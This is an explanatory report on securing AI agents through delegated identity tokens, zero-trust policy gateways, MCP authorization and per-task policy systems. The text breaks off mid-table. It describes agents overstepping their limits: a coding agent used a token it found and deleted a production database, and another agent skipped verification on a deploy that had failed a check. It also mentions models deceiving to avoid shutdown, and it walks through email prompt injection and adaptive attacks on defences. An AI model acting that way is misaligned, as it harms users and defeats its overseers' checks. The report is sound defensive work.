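# Zero trust, network segmentation, just-in-time access and human approval for AI agents

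## What an agent can reach, and the controls that limit it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions and carrying them out with software tools. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can send an email, change a file or make a payment. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists managing calendars, analysing security data and deploying software among the possible uses. Each of these jobs requires access to a resource such as a mailbox, a database or a cloud account. An agent that makes a mistake, or that an attacker has hijacked, can do whatever that access allows.

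Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource. It was developed for human users and conventional programs, and security engineers are now adapting four of its methods to agents: checking every request against a policy, dividing networks into zones, granting permissions only for as long as a task needs them, and having a person approve sensitive actions. These methods are meant to work even when the model behaves badly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, assumes that the model is an unreliable judge of what it may do, but not that it is malicious. The review treats a model's decision to act as a proposal that other software must approve or reject.

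### From the model's output to an effect in the world

Take an accounts agent, an invented case that returns in the sections on the individual controls. It reads email from suppliers, looks up their invoices in a database and pays the ones that are due. Each time it does one of these things it makes a tool call, which is one request by an agent to a program or service. A payment goes through five steps:

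1. The application that runs the agent gives the model the user's task and a list of tools. Each entry on the list has a name, a description in ordinary language and the parameters that the tool takes.
2. The model writes a structured piece of text that names the payment tool and fills in the parameters: the supplier, the amount, the account number. Nothing outside the model has changed yet.
3. The application sends the request to the payment service together with a credential, meaning a key, password or token that the service accepts as proof of permission.
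4. The service checks the credential and the parameters, and the money moves.
5. The service returns a result. The application adds it to the text from which the model is working, and the model chooses its next action.

The model can reach the bank only through ordinary software that turns its output into a payment, and a control in that software can block the payment.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for discovering and calling tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. The project's documentation, Model Context Protocol (2025), distinguishes the host, the client and the server. The host is the application the user runs, the client is a connector inside the host, and the server offers the tools.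 The accounts agent's host might connect to one server for the mailbox, another for the invoice database and another for payments.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, describes two main messages. A client sends `tools/list` to learn which tools a server offers, and `tools/call`, with a tool's name and arguments, to use one. A server may vary the list according to what each caller's credentials permit. The specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access. It recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call, so an application can conform to the protocol without ever asking anyone for approval.

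In its July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the opening handshake and the session that followed it, so each request is now independent. This suits systems that check each call separately, because a server can no longer rely on approval given earlier in a protocol session. Each request does include the client's identity, but in the project's sample this is a name and version number that the client supplies itself. The server still needs a credential to establish whose authority is behind the request.

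### Why the credential sets the limit of the damage

A service cannot check why a request was made. If the credential sent with the request covers the operation, the service performs it. Surapani and colleagues point out that possession of a fixed API key (a secret string that a program presents to a service) is enough to gain access, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce".

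In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent had searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS's founder, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, had created the token to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it also authorized every other operation in the API of Railway, the company's cloud provider, including deleting storage. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, shows that the command was a single request containing the token and specifying the volume to delete. The live data and the backups were on the same volume. The founder also complained that Railway's API did not require confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped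 a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026).

Railway did recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since given both routes the 48-hour window. The model's poor judgement started the incident, but the token's reach and the lack of an undo determined how bad it was. The case also shows that an agent can use any credential it can find, including those nobody meant to give it.

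A reviewer cannot work out what an agent can reach by inspecting its permissions one at a time. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that an agent can chain permissions that look harmless separately into something dangerous, and that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access. For an accounts agent, for example, reading supplier email is harmless by itself, and paying invoices is part of the job. But anyone can write to the mailbox, so an agent that does both may let a stranger trigger a payment from the company's bank account.

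Agents don't always pick the least powerful tool that can do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which 6 of them chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Agents therefore tend to use permissions they don't need, even when no attacker is present.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes how the company screens its own coding agent and gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

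Overreach occurs when an agent goes beyond what the user authorized, with no attacker involved. Anthropic calls this "overeager" behavior. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while reserving gym classes for its user, and could not reverse the removal. The PocketOS deletion is also overreach, since one of Anthropic's examples is an agent using a credential it happened to find.

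In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far an action's effects extend. For example, it might assume a database is a test copy when other people are relying on it.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, to turn it from the user's task to the attacker's. This works because the last step of a tool call adds outside text to the material the model uses to decide what to do. Suppose an email in the accounts agent's mailbox looks like an ordinary invoice reminder but contains a line, invisible to a human reader, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that payment should go to a new account. If the model takes this as an instruction, it will use the right tool and a valid credential to request payment of a real invoice from a real supplier, but with the wrong account number. Access control has trouble stopping this because the agent must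 be able to pay invoices, and the request looks very much like an ordinary invoice payment.

The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own and might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it was judging its own products at a time when it used Sonnet 4.6 for screening. But the Australian guidance states that some AI systems have already shown a capacity for strategic deception, such as giving false information or hiding what they can do.

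It is hard to say how often each cause is responsible. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents and blames overreach for the examples it has published, including an attempt to run changes against a production database. But Anthropic chose those examples from its own staff's use of a coding agent, where hostile email is presumably rare, so we can learn little from them about an agent that reads messages from strangers all day.

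For access control, though, the cause matters less, because, as Anthropic observes, the defence in all four cases is to block the action. A payment service that rejects unknown account numbers will do so whether the model was deceived, confused or scheming. It does matter that the agent cannot switch the check off. In another incident from Anthropic's log, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent, without any attacker telling it to, tried again with an option that skipped verification.

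### Why service accounts fit agents badly

Companies have long given programs, such as a nightly backup job or a script that sends invoices, their own logins, called service accounts. These accounts work badly for AI agents, although they are the obvious choice.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish agents from conventional service accounts by the program that uses the login. A conventional service account runs stable code against resources specified in advance. An agent turns a goal into calls as it runs, chooses among its available tools, lets outside text influence its later choices and may hand parts of the task to other agents. This matters because administrators have often given service accounts more permissions than they need without bad results. If a script's account can delete every record but the script only reads them, its code acts as a second limit. An agent using the same account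 has no such limit and might use any of the account's permissions.

The set of tools may also grow. An agent that began with permission to read a calendar may later gain a connection to email or payments, and Surapani and colleagues note that it can then do more without anyone deploying new code. A permission review at launch would miss this. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent, similar to the accounts agent. Its owner gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and checks its permissions only once. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow inherits all of that access and approves payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every request.

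Tightening an agent's permissions requires knowing the minimum access it needs. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish that minimum for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". If an administrator grants too little access, the agent fails halfway through its work, while granting too much recreates the problem of the over-broad service account.

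### Where each control acts

Least privilege is the principle that a user or program holds only the permissions its current job needs. It takes effect before any tool call, when someone decides which tools the agent gets and what its credentials can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent's permissions should change as its task changes. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea of setting permissions for each task to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, and says that companies settled for permissions by job role because reissuing an employee's access for every task was impractical. An agent's task, however, arrives as text that software can read, so a program can work out the permissions when it assigns the work.

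Zero trust is a security model in which every request is checked against policy and none is trusted because of where it comes from. NIST SP 800-207 describes the standard architecture. The check happens after the AI model writes a request and before the service carries it out. A payment request from a company's own agent on the company's network gets the same scrutiny as one from outside.

With just-in-time access, a system grants a permission when a task requires it and withdraws it when the task ends or a time limit passes. The alternative is standing privilege, a permission that the agent holds all the time. Just-in-time access takes effect when the application needs a credential for the request, so the accounts agent would have no power to pay anyone between payments.

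Network segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only listed connections between them. If an agent's zone has no route to an address, the agent's requests cannot reach it, even with a valid credential. A sandbox applies the same idea more widely: it is an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Segmentation can keep a hijacked accounts agent away from the payroll system, but it can do little about a fraudulent payment instruction that the agent sends to the company's bank over a permitted route.

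An approval gate is an enforced stop that holds an action until a person allows or denies it. It comes after the model writes the request and before the service executes it. The Australian guidance says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions have to wait. The gate is only as good as the reviewer's attention, which is weakened by approval fatigue, the habit of approving repeated requests without examining them. To catch the fraudulent payment, a clerk who sees a familiar supplier and a plausible amount would have to notice that the account number is new.

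## Agent identity and delegated authority

Before a service can decide whether to carry out a tool call, it must establish which agent is calling and on whose behalf. Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who the caller is, from authorization, which determines whether that caller may take a particular action. An employee who signs in to an invoice system only has to prove their own identity, but an agent almost always acts for someone else, so the service needs both identities and evidence that connects them.

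### Borrowed logins and agents with their own identity

The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it its user's password, key or signed-in account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes this as common among individuals and companies. The service then identifies the agent as the user. If an accounts agent logs in as the finance clerk it works for and pays a fraudulent invoice, the records show that the clerk paid it, and her employer will struggle to prove otherwise. The agent also gets all of the clerk's permissions, whether or not it needs them to pay invoices.

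The same thing happens when an agent runs on a developer's laptop under the developer's account. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. RFC 8693, an internet standard for exchanging one access token for another, calls it impersonation when the service cannot distinguish the agent from the user, and delegation when the agent keeps its own identity while acting for the user. With delegation, a log can record "accounts agent, for the clerk".

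A company can require its own agents to act under delegated authority, but an online shop has little control over the agent a customer sends. If the customer has given the agent her password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. NIST reports that the standards body FIDO is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, though the work is at an early stage.

### One delegated request, step by step

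Suppose the clerk asks the accounts agent to pay this week's invoices. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, survey the existing standards that could carry her authority to the payment service. Put together, they work like this:

1. The clerk signs in through her company's identity provider, the system that manages staff accounts, using a sign-in protocol called OpenID Connect. The application receives a signed token that identifies her.
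2. The agent's program proves which program it is. Under SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), software on the company's servers checks facts about the running process, such as the machine it is on, and issues it a cryptographic identity document. Engineers call a running program a workload, and this document its workload identity. Nothing that the model writes can change it.
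3. The application sends both proofs to a token service and asks for a new token. This is the token exchange of RFC 8693, an extension of OAuth, the standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The request names the service that the agent wants to call and the permissions it wants there.
4. The token service verifies both proofs and checks that company policy lets this agent act for this clerk. It issues a token that works only at the payment service and only for paying invoices, although the clerk herself may also add suppliers and approve budgets.
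5. The application attaches the new token to the payment request. The payment service checks the token, and also checks that the caller is the agent named in it.

The token is a short signed record. For the accounts agent its main fields might look like this:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | the company's token service | who issued the token |
| `sub` | the clerk | whose authority the agent is using |
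| `act` | the accounts agent | who is acting for her |
| `aud` | the payment service | the only service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | `invoices:pay` | what the agent may do there |
| `exp` | 10:05 today | when the token expires |
| `cnf` | fingerprint of the agent's key | which key the caller must prove it holds |

Without the `act` field, the payment service would see only the clerk, as it does with a borrowed login. RFC 8693 lets `act` fields nest, so a token can list each agent through which the authority passed, but it tells services to base their decision on the current agent and treat the earlier ones as information only.

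### The confused deputy

A program that has more authority than the person instructing it can be tricked into using that authority on the person's behalf. Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to its own system directory. A user who wasn't allowed to change the billing file in that directory told the compiler to save debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

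An agent with a broad service account can be tricked in the same way. If the agent can read the whole personnel database, an intern can ask it for a director's salary, and the database will return it because the agent is an authorized caller. A delegated token identifies the intern as the source of the agent's authority, so the database can limit the agent to records that the intern may see.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as another form of the confused deputy, in which outside text leads the agent to misuse the user's authority. The delegated token helps much less here, because an agent that has read a hostile email is still working for the clerk, and the clerk is allowed to pay invoices.

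### Passing authority from one agent to another

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents. The accounts agent might ask a sub-agent to match invoices against deliveries. If it simply passes on its own token, the sub-agent can also make payments. Attenuation is the rule that each hand-over may narrow authority but never widen it. Writing $A$ for the set of actions that each party may take:

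$$A_{\text{clerk}} \supseteq A_{\text{accounts agent}} \supseteq A_{\text{sub-agent}}$$

One way to enforce the rule is to send every hand-over through the token service, which refuses to issue a token with more permissions than its parent. Another is to build the rule into the token. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, do this with a keyed checksum called HMAC, which nobody can run backwards. The issuer computes a first signature from a secret key $K$ and the token's identifier. Anyone who holds the token can then add a restriction $c_i$, such as "read only", and compute a new signature with the old one as the key:

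$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \text{identifier}), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The holder passes on only the latest signature. A recipient can add another restriction but cannot remove an earlier one, because removing it would require recovering $s_{i-1}$ from $s_i$. The issuer holds $K$, so it can recompute the whole chain to check it.

Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can branch and merge. A sub-agent that receives a narrow grant from each of two agents may be able to do more than either of them, even though each grant obeyed the rule.

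Attenuation doesn't help if a thief can use the token. An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, so it works for anyone who presents it, as a fixed API key does. Sender-constraining ties the token to a private key that only its rightful holder has. In DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), for instance, the caller uses that key to sign a fresh proof for each request, and the service checks that the key matches the fingerprint in the token. Someone who copies the token from a log file cannot produce the proof, but a hijacked agent still can because the application that runs it has the key.

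If the company discovers that the accounts agent has been hijacked, it must cancel the agent's token and every token that the agent has passed on. Many services check a token's signature without contacting the issuer, so they keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. To prevent this, services can check with the issuer or consult a list of cancelled tokens. Otherwise, tokens must expire soon enough that the delay matters little.

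### What the MCP authorization specification covers

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's July 2026 version, sets out optional authorization rules, built on OAuth, for servers that an agent reaches over HTTP. A server that runs as a local process and communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment on the machine.

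The agent's client first sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it and indicates where to find the authorization server, which issues tokens. The reply should also list the permissions, or scopes, that the request needs. The client opens a browser page where the user grants access, then collects a token and attaches it to every later request. The client must specify which MCP server the token is for, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other.

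Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the client's token on to another service. A server that needs to call a bank, for example, must obtain a separate token for the bank. The document requires the user's consent for each newly registered client when a server connects many clients to an outside service under a single fixed identity. Otherwise, an attacker could obtain a token without the user's agreement, which is one version of the confused deputy problem.

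Some of the protection depends on the authorization server, and the specification does not define that server's internal design. Binding a token to one MCP server works only if the authorization server supports it. The specification recommends short-lived tokens but does not require them.

The rules for adding permissions also work against attenuation. When an agent lacks a scope, the server identifies the missing one and the client can request a new token. The Model Context Protocol calls for the client to request its earlier scopes along with the new one, so that it does not lose access it may need again. An agent that starts by reading files and later has to write one will therefore request both permissions, and its authority is likely to grow as it works unless the user or the authorization server refuses.

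The largest omission concerns chains of agents. Dantuluri and Sundi point out that the specification doesn't narrow authority at each hand-over or record the chain of agents behind a request. Many servers lack even basic authentication. A study by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, found that over 40% of 7,973 live remote MCP servers exposed tools with no authentication. All 119 OAuth servers the study tested had at least one authentication flaw.

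### What agent frameworks and standards lack

Dantuluri and Sundi then ask whether existing systems would contain an agent whose output an attacker fully controls. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that acquires permissions beyond its task, and a compromised sub-agent. They derive eight requirements from these threats and check nine standards and token formats against them. The table lists the ones they judge to meet each requirement in full. Biscuit is a token format that, like macaroons, lets a holder add restrictions but not remove them. Mutual TLS is another way to tie a token to its holder.

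| Requirement | Standards that fully meet it |
|---|---|
| Each agent's authority traces back to a grant by a person | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Each hand-over can only narrow authority | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A token works only for the program it was issued to | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Credentials are short-lived | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | SPIFFE |
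| Revocation promptly reaches the points that check requests | None |
| A tamper-evident log links each action to its delegation chain | None |
| Software outside the model makes the access decision | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

So a company could adopt all nine and still have to build, largely for itself, a reliable audit log and a way to revoke access along a delegation chain. It would also have to work out how to combine the rest, since Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard method for producing a token that is narrowed in scope, tied to its holder, short-lived and checked outside the model at every hand-over.

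They also examined the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three software frameworks for building agents, along with the MCP authorization specification. For LangGraph, they replaced the model with a scripted agent and tested whether forbidden tool calls went through. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification. The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements. None of them claims to be an authorization system, so developers have to meet the requirements themselves. A separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, covering LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit, found that none of them rechecked the model's calls by default against the actual values in each call.

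MCP did somewhat better, with partial protection against stolen tokens and none against the other three threats. Its individual grades are less dependable. Dantuluri and Sundi give it partial coverage of key rotation and revocation in one table and none in another. For audit logs, they give it no coverage in the first table and partial coverage in the second. They also give it full marks for short-lived credentials, which the specification only recommends.

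To show that the gap can be closed, they wrote a broker of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. It issues a narrower token at each hand-over and checks every call. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent with an ordinary bearer token could take all 8,100 possible actions, while one behind the broker could take 1.5 on average. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop.

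These results show that the code works as designed. The drop from 8,100 actions to 1.5 follows from the set-up, because the sub-agents' tasks needed about 1.5 actions and the broker allowed nothing else. The tests used no live model and did not connect the broker to any of the frameworks. A broker that agents reach over a network would presumably take longer than a few microseconds to respond. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker for others to test.

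In the one attack that succeeded, as expected, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use a stolen token. The paper's claim that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks holds only in a narrow sense. The broker stops a manipulated agent from exceeding the authority it was given, but nothing in the design would detect a harmful action within that authority.

### NIST's agent identity project

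NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) handles the US government's work on these problems. It builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. Booth and colleagues proposed a project on agent identity in their February 2026 concept paper and took comments until 2 April. They wanted to find out how to distinguish agents from people, link an agent to the user it serves, and log its actions so that nobody can later alter the record or deny what happened. They planned to start with agents inside companies and address agents from untrusted outside sources later. Their candidate standards included MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE.

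Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports a conference talk by Ryan Galluzzo, one of the concept paper's authors. He said the centre had received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached. Respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards or adaptations of existing ones, and more favoured adapting existing ones. The centre has since decided to look at consumer agents as well as company ones.

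In September, NIST (2026) finalized general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments on the concept paper, available on an online resource hub. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now use for AI.) In October, NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for such systems, of which there are ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The principles call for giving agents their own accountable identities and minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for separating what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try.

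The practice guide has not yet been published, so companies deploying agents have a list of goals from NIST but no tested design to copy. In November 2026 the project page still gave the status as "Soliciting Comments", with feedback accepted on a rolling basis. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a talk that month, described the demonstration project as one still being planned. According to Biometric Update, NIST also accepts that current standards and technology do not fully satisfy all ten principles.

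### What a valid identity leaves open

These mechanisms don't stop the attack in which an email supplies false bank details. The payment service can check every field of the token correctly and still send the money to the attacker, because the token doesn't contain the account number. The model took that number from the email and put it in the request parameters.

Surapani and colleagues call authentication "necessary but insufficient" for this reason. They argue that a decision about a tool call should combine a record of who passed authority to whom with a record of where the information behind the request came from. The token carries the first record, which shows that the clerk passed authority to the agent. The second would show that the account number came from a stranger's email.

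A more detailed token can close part of the gap. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that replaces broad scopes with specific permissions, so a token could authorize one payment of a stated amount to a stated account. The protection depends on where those details come from. If the agent copies the account number from the email, the token will authorize the fraudulent payment. If the token service instead takes the number from the company's supplier register, it won't match the one in the agent's payment request, and the payment service can refuse the payment.

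## Zero trust: checking every tool call against a policy

To refuse the fraudulent payment, some part of the system has to compare the account number in every payment request with the one in the supplier register. Zero trust is built around checks like this.

Companies used to concentrate their defences at the edge of the network. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, the NIST publication also known as SP 800-207, explain that an attacker who got past that edge could then move between internal systems unhindered. They recommend assuming that an attacker is already inside. Their seven tenets are, in brief:

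1. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs the same protection, wherever on the network it starts.
3. The company grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. Policy depends on changing facts, such as who is asking, from what device, at what time and after what recent behaviour.
5. The company monitors the security of all its devices and software.
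6. It authenticates and authorizes before allowing access, and may do so again during a session.
7. It collects data on requests and traffic and uses it to improve the policy.

The third tenet is too loose for agents. Rose and colleagues accept a check on the requester made only "sometime recently". That is reasonable for an employee who signed in ten minutes ago and is presumably still the same person, but an agent may have read a hostile email since then. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue for authorizing each tool call separately.

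### The decision point and the enforcement point

In NIST's architecture, every request must pass through a policy enforcement point, which carries out the decisions of a policy decision point. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which decides whether to allow the request, and a policy administrator, which issues any credential needed and signals the enforcement point to open or close the connection.

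They compare the arrangement to airport security. Passengers pass a checkpoint, and beyond it everyone in the boarding area is trusted equally. Since the checkpoint has no control over what happens past it, the trusted area should be as small as possible, which means putting the check close to the resource. The parts correspond to the accounts agent's system roughly as follows:

| NIST's component | In the accounts agent's system |
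|---|---|
| Subject | The agent, acting for the clerk |
| Resource | The mailbox, the invoice database, the payment service |
| Policy enforcement point | A gateway between the agent's application and its tools |
| Policy engine | A program that compares each call with the company's rules |
| Policy administrator | The token service, which issues a credential once the engine approves |
| Other sources of information | The identity provider, the supplier register, the log of earlier calls |

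A payment then goes through six steps:

1. **Proposal.** The model writes a request to pay an invoice from a supplier, here called Marlow Paper, and fills in the amount and the account number.
2. **Interception.** The application has no direct connection to the payment service, so the request arrives at the gateway, which holds it.
3. **Gathering attributes.** The decision point reads the token to learn which agent is calling and for whom. It looks up Marlow's account number in the supplier register and does not rely on the model for it.
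4. **Decision.** The policy engine evaluates the rules and returns an answer.
5. **Execution or refusal.** If the answer is yes, the gateway attaches the payment credential and forwards the request. If not, it returns an error and a reason, and the model can try something else.
6. **Log entry.** The gateway records the request, the facts behind the decision, the rule that applied and the outcome, including for refused requests.

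Step 4 can have more than two possible answers. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three: authorize, block, or obtain whatever is missing. If a traveller has set a $100 limit on a flight, the system authorizes an $80 fare. For a $120 fare, it shows her the $20 excess and asks whether to raise the limit. She can change her own limit but cannot override the airline's business rules, so the system blocks any request that breaks one of those rules.

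These checks work only if every call goes through the gateway. The PocketOS agent used a credential it found in a file. If the accounts agent could reach the payment service that way, the gateway could not refuse the call. The gateway, not the agent, should therefore hold the payment credential.

### Why the model cannot make the decision

The policy check is needed even if the developer instructs the model never to pay an unknown account, because an email that leads the model to attempt such a payment can also lead it to treat the payment as permitted.

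Dantuluri and Sundi built a small system of this kind, in which the agent held one broad credential and decided for itself what it was allowed to do. The hijacked agent succeeded in all four of their attacks. This result was guaranteed because they let the attacker control everything the model wrote, but it illustrates their argument that a model that controls access will grant it to an attacker once hijacked.

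Having a second model make the decision offers limited protection if that model reads the same hostile text. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) cites an earlier study in which attackers who adapted their attack to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences tested, including some that used a language model as the guard.

A conventional policy engine is much harder to manipulate because it never receives the email. It compares the tool name and arguments with its rules and always returns the same answer for the same inputs.

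### A policy for the accounts agent

A short policy for the accounts agent might look like this, with amounts in dollars:

```
allow read_email    when folder == "supplier invoices"
allow find_invoice  for any invoice number
allow pay_invoice   when supplier is in the register
                     and account == the register's account for that supplier
                     and amount <= 5000
deny everything else
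```

Suppose the model follows the hidden line in the email and calls `pay_invoice` to pay Marlow's invoice of $1,840 to an account ending in 9036. The engine finds the rule for `pay_invoice` and tests its conditions. Marlow is in the register, and the amount is under the limit. But the register lists Marlow's account as ending in 2210, so the rule does not allow the call. No other rule allows it either, so the last line of the policy applies. The gateway refuses the payment and records why.

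The last line, known as default deny, also blocks attacks that the policy's author never considered. For example, an attacker might tell the agent to change Marlow's details in the register first, or to email the supplier list to a stranger. The policy has no rule for the tools the agent would need, such as `update_supplier`, so it denies the calls.

But the policy will also refuse a legitimate payment when Marlow has changed banks. A person then has to confirm the change and update the register before the agent can pay. That delay is sensible for bank details but would be irritating for many other kinds of data. The register also becomes a target, because an attacker who can get a false account number into it no longer needs to deceive the agent.

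### Rules over tools and arguments: Progent

A finance department can write four rules by hand for an agent with one job. A general assistant may both book flights and summarize email, and rules loose enough to allow every task would stop few attacks. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system that accepts hand-written rules and can also use a language model to write new ones for each task.

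Each Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions on its arguments. A forbidding rule takes priority over an allowing one, and Progent refuses any call that no rule covers. By default, it returns the reason for a refusal to the agent so the agent can continue with the rest of the task. The rule language compares arguments with fixed values or text patterns, so a rule for the accounts policy above would have to contain Marlow's account number.

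To generate rules, a model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes an initial policy before the agent has seen any outside content. The policy may need to change as the agent learns more. In the developers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs more tools. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would require another tool.

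The legitimate request for more access and the attacker's request both come from text that the agent has read. Progent does not try to distinguish them. It uses an SMT solver, a program that can prove logical statements about all possible values of a variable, to determine whether a proposed policy would allow anything that the current one does not. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

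$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any other change is an expansion and goes to an approver, which can be a person or a fixed setting such as "always deny". Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals. An attacker who deceives the model that writes the rules still needs the approver to accept any expansion.

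Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the benchmark researchers most often use to compare these defences. AgentDojo gives an agent simulated tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, and plants attacks in the data the agent's tools return. *AgentDojo* (2024) defines three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when not under attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker gets what they wanted. The benchmark has 629 attacked cases, according to *ActGov* (2026).

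The current version of the Progent paper reports that attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% when OpenAI's GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the rules, while the agent remained about as good at its tasks. Other models gave similar results. Claude Sonnet 4 already resisted most attacks, and Progent reduced their success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. A defence that removed whole tools without looking at their arguments did worse than Progent on both security and task completion, because it either blocked a tool the agent needed or allowed any call to it.

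The 1.0% attack success rate depended on how well GPT-4o wrote the rules and had little to do with the monotonic guarantee, because the researchers accepted every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. GPT-4o's initial policy, with no updates, had already cut attack success to 2.5%. Attack success was lower when the researchers instead denied every expansion. It reached zero when a person reviewed the rules, but the researchers assumed that this reviewer was alert to security and would reject a malicious address. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so such a reviewer would have had few to examine.

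Ordinary benchmark attacks don't take the defence into account. Shi and colleagues also tried three kinds of adaptive attack, which do, including text telling the rule-writing model to allow every tool. Attack success rose only slightly. *guardscope* (2026) counts only one published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, which used a single attack template against Progent on AgentDojo. Progent withstood it. But in *Only What You've Signed up For*, adaptive attackers got past policies selected by a language model in around 10% of the banking scenarios, though in none of the other three areas. Banking is the area closest to the accounts agent's work.

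### Policies for the context of each task: Conseca

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes another way to write a policy for each task. Its system, Conseca, developed at Google, gives a language model the user's request, the tools' documentation, and any other information the developer has decided to trust, such as the user's name and a list of colleagues' addresses. The model writes the constraints and a plain-language reason for each, which a person can inspect. Ordinary software then enforces the constraints.

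The model that writes the policy is never given untrusted content such as the body of an email, so an email can't influence the rules. (*Only What You've Signed up For* describes Conseca as exposed to injection because a model writes and enforces its policy at run time, but this does not match Tsai and Bagdasarian's account.) The drawback is that the rules can't account for anything the agent will learn only by reading that content. If the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in her manager's email, Conseca has to write the rules without access to those instructions.

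Tsai and Bagdasarian did not run Conseca on AgentDojo, so it has no attack success rate to set beside Progent's. They made up 20 office tasks on a Linux computer and used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the agent, averaging over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
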